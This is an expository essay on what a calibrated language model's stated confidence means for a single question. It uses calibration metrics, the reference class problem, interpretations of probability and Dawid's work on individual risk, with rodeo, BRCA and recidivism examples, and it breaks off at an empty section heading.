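# What a Calibrated Model's Confidence Means on a Single Question

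## What calibration measures and what it leaves open for one question

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes give wrong answers, and these often read exactly like right ones. Researchers therefore try to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, which is called the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent of them are right.

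Meteorologists worked on how to grade probability forecasts long before language models existed, and psychologists were testing people for calibration by the 1970s. In all these uses, calibration describes a collection, such as a season of rain forecasts or a test of a thousand questions. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question has only an answer and perhaps a stated confidence of "70 per cent", and it is surprisingly hard to say how the record on other questions bears on this one.

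### The definition and two ways to score it

The definition that later work usually cites comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Let a question $X$ and its correct answer $Y$ come at random from some population. The model returns an answer $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$. It is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

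The formula means that among all the questions on which the confidence is exactly $p$, the share of correct answers is $p$. It conditions only on the confidence, not on the subject of the question or the person asking. The probability on the left is also defined over a population of questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the definition "depends crucially on the distribution". An unchanged model can therefore become miscalibrated when the mix of questions changes.

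Nobody can check the formula directly, because confidence can take any value and a test has finitely many questions. Researchers sort the answers into bins instead, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model lies on its diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the plot into one number:

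$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose 60 answers fall in a bin with average confidence 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while the other 40 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.6 and 24 of them are right. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

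ECE depends on the number of bins, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that a predictor with uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high. The choice of estimator may matter less than it sounds, and it is a smaller concern than what a low ECE can hide. When Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared two confidence signals on five models and four sets of questions, switching estimators changed the difference between the signals by only 0.005 to 0.027.

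The other common score is older. Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau wanted a way of grading rain forecasts that would give forecasters no reason to report anything except what they thought. In the form now usual for questions with a right and a wrong outcome, the Brier score is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. An answer given with confidence 0.7 costs 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his own figures are twice as large.)

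Suppose an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$. The expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which equals $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = q$, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting $q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. But the proof only assumes that this one answer has a probability of being right.

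### Seventy right out of a hundred

Suppose a model answers 50 history questions and 50 chemistry questions, giving 70 per cent confidence to each answer. It gets 45 of the history questions and 25 of the chemistry questions right, or 70 out of 100. All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero even though the model was much more accurate on history than on chemistry.

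A student asks this model a chemistry question and sees "70 per cent". That figure matches the model's accuracy on the whole test, but only half of its chemistry answers were right. If the pattern holds, a student who asks only about chemistry will get a wrong answer half the time. The calibration error did not reflect this because the model's confidence was 20 points too low on history and 20 points too high on chemistry, and the two errors cancel in a shared bin. When the subjects are scored separately, each has an ECE of 0.2.

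The 50 per cent success rate on chemistry questions may be a better estimate for this question than the model's stated confidence, but that doesn't make it the right one. The chemistry questions can be divided again into groups with different success rates, such as organic and inorganic, and there is no obvious place to stop dividing. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

It also helps to compare models that give identical answers to the 100 questions and differ only in their confidence.

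| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | Confidence on one chemistry question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 on everything | 0 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 on history, 0.5 on chemistry | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 1 on every right answer, 0 on every wrong one | 0 | 0 | 1 or 0 |

All of these models are perfectly calibrated on the test, but they give different confidences for the student's question. The model that always gives 70 per cent is perfectly calibrated even though it doesn't distinguish between questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) use the same example in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* when they call calibration a "population-level property". Brier gave a weather version in 1950, in which a forecaster with no skill should forecast a 0.3 probability of rain every day during a period when it rains three days in ten. The resulting Brier score, in its modern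 form, is also 0.21.

The model that distinguishes the subjects has the better Brier score, which is a reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.7 for the chemistry question. This doesn't establish 0.5 as the question's true probability, because the score can keep improving as a model makes finer distinctions, until its confidence is 1 or 0 on every question and no uncertainty remains.

The student cannot settle the matter by looking up the answer. If the model's answer was wrong, it may be one of the 30 wrong answers in every 100 that a calibrated 70 per cent requires. Even a calibrated 99 per cent allows one wrong answer in 100, and a calibrated 1 per cent allows one right answer in 100. A single outcome is compatible with every confidence strictly between 0 and 1, so it can refute only a claim of certainty. It does give weak evidence for one confidence over another. A wrong answer favours 0.5 over 0.7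 by 5 to 3, and a right answer favours 0.7 over 0.5 by 7 to 5. To learn more, the student needs more questions, and has to decide which questions count as the same kind.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern appears in real tests. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across all question sets, the models stated 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and nearly all were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension. Psychologists have long known of a similar hard-easy effect in people. Michael and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that harder questions lower accuracy more than they lower confidence, because confidence is only a noisy signal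 of accuracy.

One of their question sets seems to avoid this difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model must guess the age at death and state how likely the guess is to be within a certain number of years of the true age. The researchers could compute the correct probability for each question from the U.S. Social Security Administration's life tables, because the question describes the person only by sex and age and so determines which class of people to count. A question about a compound's boiling point doesn't determine such a class. On the hardest version of the age questions, the models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2 per cent, while the correct figure was 9.6 per cent.

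### Where the number comes from

Researchers measure a model's confidence using the probabilities of its tokens, a confidence score it generates as text, or the agreement among its repeated answers. These measures can differ widely for the same question.

A model builds its text from tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Before producing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is the letter B, the probability of "B" can serve directly as the confidence. For a longer answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens and usually correct for length, since a product of many fractions is small whatever the answer. This method is awkward when the model can word its answer freely, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer but have different token probabilities.

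The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a probability. The answers' correctness was the same in both contexts. The ranking of the answers changed as well as the scale of the scores, with right answers outranking wrong ones more often in the second context.

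Asking the model for a number is simpler. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models for a best guess and a percentage, and found that the models of that time consistently overstated their confidence. A stated number is generated text, so its tokens also have probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid method that averages over the possible first decimal digits of the stated confidence, weighting each digit by the model's probability for it.

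Wei and colleagues measured agreement by asking a model the same question 100 times, with the usual randomness in its choice of tokens switched on, and counting how often the most common answer appeared. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) had used ten samples in a similar way, because many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues group the samples by meaning, so that every way of saying Paris counts as the same answer, and take the largest group's share of the samples. By this measure, they found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to be assistants, which are the ones most people use, were not reliably well calibrated.

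Agreement among repeated answers shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be false. If a model names Rome as the capital of France in 70 of 100 attempts, this method gives a confidence of 70 per cent, although all 70 answers are wrong. *Position* (2026) proposes comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question, so "70 per cent" would mean that 70 in 100 of those attempts are correct. This is attractive because it allows accuracy to be measured on a single question. However, the student reads only one attempt, which is either right or wrong. And if the model gives the same answer every time, the share of correct attempts can only be 0 or 1.

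There is not yet strong evidence that any of these signals is the real confidence behind the others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares them on one small model, with 50 questions from each test. On difficult science questions, agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness and stated confidence had 0.21, a difference well within the margin of error. On competition mathematics, the researchers could extract a stated number in only 3 of 50 cases. Users also have little other evidence to rely on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any, though they describe their review as an illustration and may have missed some.

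### What kind of probability it could be

Even if the source is fixed and the student sees a stated 70 per cent, what the number means depends on what a probability is, and philosophers have several answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes probability as the support that evidence gives to a claim, as someone's degree of confidence, and as a physical feature of the world.

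On the frequency reading, a probability is the rate at which something happens in a class of cases or a long run of trials. Calibration describes rates of this kind. On this reading, the chemistry question has no probability until someone names the class it belongs to, and the probability is then 0.7 or 0.5 depending on the class.

A credence is a degree of belief. One traditional way to measure it is by betting. A person with credence 0.7 in an answer regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is right. People can have credences about single questions, and different people can have different credences in the same answer. Whether a language model has beliefs, or only outputs that work like them, is a separate question.

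Chance is supposed to exist independently of what anyone believes, like the chance that a particular radium atom decays within 10,000 years. Propensity theories, such as Karl Popper's, explain it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. A compound's boiling point is already fixed, so it seems that a given answer about it can't have a 70 per cent chance of being right, though the random choice of tokens might give the model some chance of producing the right answer.

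The classical reading, which goes back to Laplace, divides probability equally among the possible outcomes when the evidence favours none of them. With four options and no relevant knowledge, each gets a quarter. But the result can depend on how one describes the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if one spreads the probability evenly over length, 1/4 if over the area of a face, and 1/8 if over volume.

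On the logical reading, a probability is the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, a relation similar to logical implication but weaker. The 70 per cent would then be correct if the available evidence supported the answer to that degree. Rudolf Carnap worked out such degrees of support for very simple formal languages. He found infinitely many ways of assigning them that allow learning from experience, and critics have never accepted that logic alone determines which one to use.

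The student's 70 per cent thus matches the frequency of right answers in one collection of questions but not in another. It may also be a credence or a measure of evidence, neither of which can be read directly from a count of right answers. When a calibrated model gives 70 per cent confidence on a single question, what fact, if any, makes 70 the right number for that question and 50 the wrong one?

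## The reference class problem, shown on one rodeo visitor

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1876, when he asked for the probability that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and also to the class of people with consumption, who die sooner. Venn saw that every person or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, later gave the reference class problem its name.

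A newer example, about a man at a rodeo, has numbers small enough to check by hand. They turn out to need a repair.

### Did Alfred pay?

L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the gatecrasher case in 1977 as a puzzle about legal proof. More people are at a rodeo than paid to get in, and nobody recorded who paid. Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, gives a version in which only 25 of 500 people paid, so the probability that a visitor called Alfred did not pay is 0.95. A civil court normally needs to find only that a claim is more likely than not, yet it seems wrong to fine Alfred on this evidence. Bolinger argues that a fine runs too great a risk of wronging him, since he may have paid. She distinguishes having a high credence in a claim from accepting it, which means treating the question as closed. On her view, a judge could have a credence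 of 0.95 that Alfred did not pay and still be wrong to accept it.

In an appendix she asks whether the judge should have such a credence at all, and she changes the numbers. Now there are 1,000 visitors, of whom 10 paid. Ten are former boy scouts, and 9 of these paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of these paid. Alfred is a Canadian and a former scout. The share who did not pay is 0.99 among all visitors, 0.1 among the scouts and 0.33 among the Canadians. A court would find against Alfred if it used the share for all visitors, but for him if it used the share for the scouts or the Canadians.

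Roth and Tolbert (2025) quote this example in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* and add that Alfred is the only Canadian scout, to explain why no data exist for that narrower class. Together with the counts, this addition implies that Alfred paid. Only ten people paid, including nine scouts and two Canadians, so at least one payer was both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, so the probability that he did not pay is 0.

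Bolinger leaves the case open because she does not say that Alfred is the only Canadian scout. If another Canadian scout was there and paid, Alfred could be both the one scout and the one Canadian who did not pay. Even then, her counts limit the share of Canadian scouts who did not pay. It is 0 or 1/2 if there are two Canadian scouts and 1/3 if all three Canadians are scouts, so it cannot be near 0.99.

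An eleventh payer is enough to fix the version with a single Canadian scout. The figures below use twelve, which gives a slightly larger margin.

| Class | People | Paid | Share who did not pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All visitors | 1,000 | 12 | 0.988 |
| Former scouts | 10 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Canadian former scouts | 1 (Alfred) | unknown | 0 or 1 |

Alfred may or may not have paid. If he did, ten of the twelve payers are scouts or Canadians and two are neither. If he didn't, the split is eleven and one.

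Larger groups would not remove the difference between the Canadians and the scouts. Treated as samples, three Canadians and ten scouts are so few that the difference could easily be luck. One non-payer in three is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent, and one in ten with anything from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. If every count in the first three rows were a thousand times larger and Alfred were still the only Canadian scout, the shares would be the same, but luck would no longer be a plausible explanation for the difference.

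### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well when one class lies inside another. Every scout at the rodeo is a visitor, so the scouts' rate replaces the visitors' rate. A forecaster who gave each of the ten scouts a 0.988 probability of not having paid would get a Brier score of 0.88, against 0.09 for a forecaster who gave each of them 0.1. (That is an average over ten people. If Alfred is the scout who did not pay, 0.988 was the better forecast for him.)

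The advice fails when classes merely overlap, and Roth and Tolbert build this into their definition of the problem. Let $F = 1$ mean that a visitor did not pay. The problem arises for a visitor $e$ who belongs to two classes $S_i$ and $S_j$ when

$$S_i \not\subset S_j, \quad S_j \not\subset S_i \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[F=1 \mid S_i] \neq \Pr[F=1 \mid S_j].$$

By this definition, the conflict between 0.1 and 0.33 is a reference class problem, but the conflict between 0.988 and 0.1 is not. Reichenbach's rule doesn't resolve the first conflict, because the Canadians are the smaller class and the scouts have the better statistics. Reichenbach himself acknowledged that such cases have no formal solution, and he held that the only course is to collect more data on the people who belong to both classes, which at this rodeo means only Alfred.

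Sometimes one more observation does settle the matter. Roth and Tolbert discuss an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a woman gave the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, so his race made it likely that he was an attendant. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so the rate of attendants among men out of uniform was zero, and she could see that Franklin was wearing a suit.

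A statistician might prefer to combine Alfred's classes instead of choosing between them, by assuming that being a scout and being Canadian are independent both among the people who paid and among those who didn't. Of the 12 payers, 9 are scouts and 2 are Canadians, so the expected number of Canadian scouts among them is 12 × 9/12 × 2/12 = 1.5. Among the 988 non-payers it is 988 × 1/988 × 1/988, or about 0.001. The odds that Alfred paid are then 1,482 to 1, much higher than the odds from either class alone. This is reasonable if each trait is separate evidence of having paid, in a crowd where hardly anyone did. It would be a mistake if, say, the scouts and the Canadians came on the same coach and the driver collected the fares, because both traits would then be evidence of the same thing, that Alfred came on that coach. The counts include no other Canadian scout to test the assumption on.

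Wesley Salmon set a stricter condition, requiring the class to be homogeneous, which means that no further division of it changes the probability. The ten scouts don't look homogeneous in the raw counts, because each of the 511 ways of dividing them into two groups leaves one group without the single non-payer, and so with a non-payment rate of 0. One needs more scouts to learn whether any of these differences is more than luck, but the number of possible divisions grows much faster than the number of scouts. As Roth and Tolbert note, Salmon's condition covers all possible divisions, so nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data. Another worry is that if earlier events determined whether each visitor would pay, a full enough description of those events would divide the visitors into classes with rates of 0 or 1.

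Bolinger considers choosing the reference class by what causes the result. A doctor examining a biopsy considers the size and shape of a growth but not the day it was found, because the doctor knows something about how tumours develop. Being a scout could affect someone's honesty, since scout training is supposed to make people honest, but it is harder to think of a causal story about being Canadian. That would favour 0.1. Roth and Tolbert reply that causal theories also need testing against data, and that several may predict equally well. Bolinger also raises a doubt from Sarah Moss's work about applying any of this to people. Alfred can choose to act differently from other scouts, so a rate among scouts may support weaker conclusions about him than a rate among tumours supports about a tumour.

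### Hájek's argument that every reading has the problem

Philosophers have usually regarded the reference class problem as a defect, often a fatal one, of the frequency interpretation of probability. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations have the same problem, at least in the versions that give any guidance.

Frequentists face this problem because Alfred's classes have different rates. Some replace the actual count with the rate that an endless series of trials would approach, but they must then say which series, for example visitors to this rodeo or scouts at any rodeo. That rate also depends on the order of the trials. If the series contains infinitely many payers and infinitely many non-payers, rearranging it can make the limiting rate anything from 0 to 1. Richard von Mises avoided the conflict by refusing to assign probabilities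 to single cases, so his approach gives the judge no probability for Alfred.

Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, defends a version of frequentism based on physics, in which a probability is a long-run frequency that almost all initial conditions of a physical system would produce. He grants that this definition won't cover everything people call a probability, and he would leave the other cases to some other interpretation. Whether one man paid at a gate seems to be one of those other cases.

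The classical reading gives Alfred different probabilities depending on how one counts the possible cases, as it did for the factory's cubes. Either Alfred paid or he did not, which gives 1/2. But one could also count every selection of 12 payers that fits the table:

- If Alfred did not pay, all the other scouts and Canadians did. The one remaining payer can be any of the visitors who are neither scouts nor Canadians (there happen to be 988 of these as well), so there are 988 selections.
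- If Alfred paid, one of the nine other scouts did not, and neither did one of the two other Canadians. The two remaining payers can be any pair from the 988, so there are 9 × 2 × 487,578 selections, or about 8.8 million.

The probability that Alfred did not pay is then 1 in 8,884. So choosing which cases to count as equally possible raises the same difficulty as choosing a reference class.

On the logical reading, the probability varies with the evidence one considers. The fact that Alfred was at the rodeo supports one figure, and his having been a scout supports another. Carnap said to use all the evidence one has. A. J. Ayer objected that each degree of support is equally a truth of logic, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer the one based on the most evidence. Even using all the evidence doesn't fix the number, because in Carnap's systems the probability also depends on the formal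 language. A language with a word for scouts but none for Canadians can give a different value from a language with both.

Most propensity theorists assign propensities to physical set-ups that could recur. "A visitor reaches the gate" and "a former scout reaches the gate" both describe Alfred's arrival, but the two set-ups may have different propensities. Some theorists instead tie the propensity to the complete state of the world at the moment Alfred reached the gate. Only one number then applies to him, but nobody could recreate that state to measure it.

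Subjectivists take probabilities to be credences, and the most permissive of them require only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability. Someone with credence 0.9 that Alfred paid and 0.3 that he did not breaks those rules. They would consider $1.20 a fair price for two tickets, one that pays a dollar if Alfred paid and one that pays a dollar if he did not, and would lose 20 cents either way. Credences of 0.012 and 0.988 would avoid that loss, but so would 0.9 and 0.1. A stricter subjectivist might require credences to match known frequencies, but would then have to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection to Jonathan Fuller's argument that doctors should read probabilities as credences about individual patients. Devanesan replies that this leaves the real problem unsolved,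 which is deciding which objective considerations should bear on the judgement.

Hájek calls the accounts that escape the reference class problem "no-theory" theories. He complains that they leave it unclear why probability should guide belief or action. This seems most damaging to the account on which a propensity belongs to one unrepeatable state of the world, since it is hard to say why a judge should care about a number that nobody can estimate. A permissive subjectivist has more of an answer, because people do act on their credences. But advice to avoid a sure loss gives very little help to a judge who doesn't yet know what to believe about Alfred.

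### Conditional probability as the remedy

Hájek then divides the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is that the probability that Alfred did not pay changes with how we classify him, so it is unclear what that probability could be. The epistemological problem is which of the available probabilities a person should use when forming a belief about Alfred or deciding what to do.

He thinks the metaphysical problem disappears if one takes conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of $A$ given $B$ from them:

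$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}.$$

Hájek instead treats conditional probability as more basic than unconditional probability, so that a probability always relates a claim to a condition. Some reasons for this have nothing to do with reference classes. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads given that someone tosses it is 1/2, even if there is no definite probability that anyone will toss it. The usual formula can't give that answer, because it divides by the probability of the toss.

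The probability that Alfred did not pay is then 0.988 given that he is a visitor, 0.1 given that he is a scout and 0.33 given that he is a Canadian. These statements are consistent, just as a town can be both north of Rome and south of Paris. Likewise, the model's answer to the student's chemistry question has a 0.7 probability of being right given that the question comes from the test, and 0.5 given that it is a chemistry question. On Hájek's view, no further fact makes either number the right one, because "the probability that this answer is right" is incomplete without a stated condition.

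Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. The judge still has to reach a view about Alfred, and the student still has to decide whether to rely on the answer. The obvious approach, conditioning on everything one knows, requires the probability that Alfred did not pay given that he is a visitor, a scout and a Canadian, and the table has no usable figure for that. Roth and Tolbert, whose main result concerns systems that make many predictions, agree that statistical tools cannot solve the problem for a single individual. Citing the statistician Philip Dawid, they argue that finite data give no access to individual probabilities.

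Even naming the class may not fix the number, because two mortality tables can give different figures for the same class. An example is the probability that Englishmen aged fifty will reach sixty-one. A period table uses the death rates of a single year: this year's rate for men of fifty, this year's rate for men of fifty-one and so on. A cohort table covers the men who are fifty now and uses the rates expected as they age. If the yearly death rate averages 0.5 per cent in the period table and 0.4 per cent in the cohort table, because medicine is improving, the probability of reaching sixty-one is 94.6 per cent in the first and 95.7 per cent in the second. The U.S. Social Security Administration, whose tables Michael and colleagues used, publishes both kinds.

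A defender of Hájek can answer that the condition should have included the assumption about future death rates. If everyone in a class has died, two tables that give different shares for that class cannot both be right. But people mostly consult mortality tables about the living, so anyone who wants a probability for John Smith at fifty has to choose an assumption about future death rates as well as a class to put him in.

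## Whether one patient has a probability of her own

In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* about her decision to have both breasts removed before any cancer appeared. She carries a faulty copy of the BRCA1 gene. She wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman".

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to take 87 per cent as her own risk of breast cancer. He thinks the figure came from the website of Myriad Genetics, a genetic testing company, which put the risk of breast cancer by age 70 at "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene. That figure describes a group and is an upper limit. Jolie's article leaves out both the "up to" and the age, and 87 per cent reads there like a fact about her.

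Dawid sorts theories of probability by what they assign probabilities to. "Groupist" theories, such as frequency theories, assign them to groups. "Individualist" theories, which include theories of credence, chance and logical probability, assign them to single events. Dawid tries both approaches. A groupist has to explain how a rate among carriers of the mutation could become Jolie's risk, whereas an individualist can give Jolie a number directly but has to explain why it should be 87 percent and not 30.

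### From the group to the patient

A frequentist can apply a group's rate to one member if the members are identical in every relevant respect, as tosses of the same coin are, but hardly anyone believes that patients are identical in this way.

Credences need a weaker condition, called exchangeability. Someone's credences about a series of cases are exchangeable if the order of the cases makes no difference to them. For example, she finds "the first two women fall ill and the third does not" exactly as credible as "the first does not and the other two do". Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a person with exchangeable credences about an endless series must be certain that the frequency will settle at some limit. If she then learns the limit and nothing else, she must adopt it as her credence for each case. So a carrier who learns that 87 per cent of carriers develop breast cancer, and who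 can't tell carriers apart, should have a credence of 0.87 that she will develop it. The carriers may still differ a great deal. Dawid compares them to students taking an exam, some brilliant and some hopeless, whose results are exchangeable for someone who doesn't know which are which.

But a patient usually knows something that sets her apart, such as her age or family history, and exchangeability then fails. Exchangeability can also hold in more than one way at once. In Dawid's example, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. He has failed 10 per cent of his other exams, and 60 per cent of the other students failed statistics. Someone who knows nothing else about the exams or the students can treat Karl's exams as exchangeable, which gives a 0.1 risk of failing, or treat the students who sit statistics as exchangeable, which gives 0.6. Each figure leaves out the evidence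 used for the other. They can be combined in principle, but this requires everyone's results in every exam and some advanced mathematics.

Karl's true risk may not be his failure rate over an unlimited number of attempts at this one exam, because each failure might lower his confidence and make the next more likely. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red and one green ball. Whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red draws always settles eventually, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the early draws. The probability of red on the first draw is plainly 1/2, so it would be odd to equate it with that eventual share.

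The rate might stop changing if one matched patients on more and more characteristics. Dawid calls this hypothetical limit the "deep" risk. He sees no good reason to expect it to exist, and evidence for it would be hard to collect, because each added characteristic shrinks the group of matching patients until only the patient herself is left.

### From the patient to the group

The opposite approach is to start with a forecaster who gives each individual a probability, on whatever grounds, and then examine what can be learned about those probabilities from the outcomes. Dawid's main example is a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every evening, based on the weather records up to that day.

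If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated. Someone who checks only the odd days will find that it rained on all of them or on none, and the forecasts fail. Dawid therefore demands calibration on every set of days that one could pick out using only the information the forecaster had, such as all Tuesdays that followed two wet days. Suppose two forecasters work from the same information, and both pass every such test over an endless series of days. If they give day $k$ the probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$, Dawid proved that

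$$p_k - q_k \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \text{ grows.}$$

In the long run, the outcomes are consistent with only one set of forecasts, even if we don't assume that each day has a true probability of rain. This result is much stronger than any from the first approach.

The result doesn't help Jolie, because it concerns only the limit. A forecaster can change any finite number of forecasts without failing a test. If Jolie were one patient in an endless series, her doctors could have told her 5 per cent instead of 87, and their record would still be valid as long as they forecast well for the later patients. The proof gives no recipe for producing such forecasts, and no method can guarantee them for every possible sequence of weather. Unlike days, patients have no natural order, and the requirements can depend on the order one chooses.

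Even in the limit, the correct forecasts depend on the information used. Suppose one doctor knows only which gene is faulty and forecasts 0.4 for every patient in a group. A second doctor who also knows the family history can give those patients different forecasts, and both doctors' forecasts can be valid as long as the second doctor's average 0.4. A third doctor who could foresee everything would give only 0s and 1s, which would also average 0.4. So an intermediate probability makes sense under this approach even if every patient's future is already determined.

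Dawid finds fault with every account of individual risk, but he wouldn't abandon the idea. He tentatively suggests stating the odds at which he would bet on the case, given everything he knows about it, and letting others test his forecasts in bulk. If his forecasts pass, people have some reason to trust the next one. He refuses to be judged by how close his forecasts come to the objective individual risks, because he thinks there are none. He also sees a reason to leave information out. Forecasts based on a few simple characteristics are easier to calibrate than those based on everything in the file, but they may ignore something that matters for this patient.

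### An interval for one offender

Courts also need to assess individuals, and forensic psychologists have argued for years over whether group data can help them do so. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke examined the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a questionnaire that sorts violent offenders into nine categories of risk. The largest category had 116 people, of whom 41, or 35 per cent, committed another violent act. Hart and colleagues calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 44 per cent for the group and 3 to 91 per cent for an individual in it, and concluded that the margins of error for individuals made the test results "virtually meaningless".

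Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, show where both intervals come from. Hart and colleagues used a standard formula that Wilson published in 1927:

$$\frac{\hat{\theta} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\theta}(1-\hat{\theta})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the share who reoffended, $n$ is the number of people followed, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With $\hat{\theta} = 41/116$ and $n = 116$, the formula gives 0.27 to 0.44. This interval estimates the rate of reoffending among all offenders, past and future, who score in that category. The 95 per cent means that if many researchers each followed a fresh sample of 116, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate. With a hundred times as many people and the same share of reoffenders, the interval would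 narrow to 0.34–0.36.

Hart and colleagues calculated the interval for an individual by keeping $\hat{\theta}$ at 0.35 and setting $n$ to 1, which gives 0.03 to 0.91. But 35 per cent of a one-person sample can't reoffend, so the result isn't a confidence interval for anything. Changing $n$ also can't turn a formula for a group's rate into one for an individual member's risk.

Hart and colleagues defended their method with a card game, in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. They gave the probability of winning a single deal as 75 per cent, with an interval of 12 to 99 per cent. Dawid answers that the player will simply win or lose, and that an interval is the wrong way to describe this. The example seems to count against Hart and colleagues, because anyone can find the probability of winning by counting the suits. The player doesn't know the next card, and a more precise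 probability wouldn't reveal it.

Imrey and Dawid go further and argue that data of this kind can't yield any interval for an offender's own risk. Suppose 60 per cent of a large group reoffend. Every member might have a risk of 60 per cent, or 60 per cent of them might be certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. If a researcher follows two randomly chosen members, the probabilities that two, one or neither of them will reoffend are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 in either case. Following more people doesn't help, as long as the researcher sees only one outcome for each. Migraine patients each have many weeks with or without an attack, which show whether some suffer more often than others, but courts can't release the same offender repeatedly to collect similar data.

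Imrey and Dawid call the offender's 35 per cent an "individualized" risk, meaning the rate in a group of people who resemble him in some chosen respects. Even that rate depends on the statistical model. When they fitted a smooth trend across all nine categories, the interval for his category became 27 to 35 per cent, which puts the estimate at about 31 per cent.

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, had objected to the use of Wilson's formula as soon as the original article appeared. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, later argued that people constantly use groups of past outcomes to judge new cases, and that confidence intervals are no obstacle to this in court. Imrey and Dawid agree that a court can prevent violence by telling high-risk groups from low-risk ones, even if nobody knows any member's own risk. If tight intervals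 for individuals were essential, they add, courts would have to give up clinical judgement too, since it can't provide them either. (They take no side on whether courts should use such questionnaires, which may build in discrimination or work badly in a new population.)

The interval of 3 to 91 per cent was a mistake, but correcting it leaves open what a court or a doctor should believe about one person.

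### Credences about a patient

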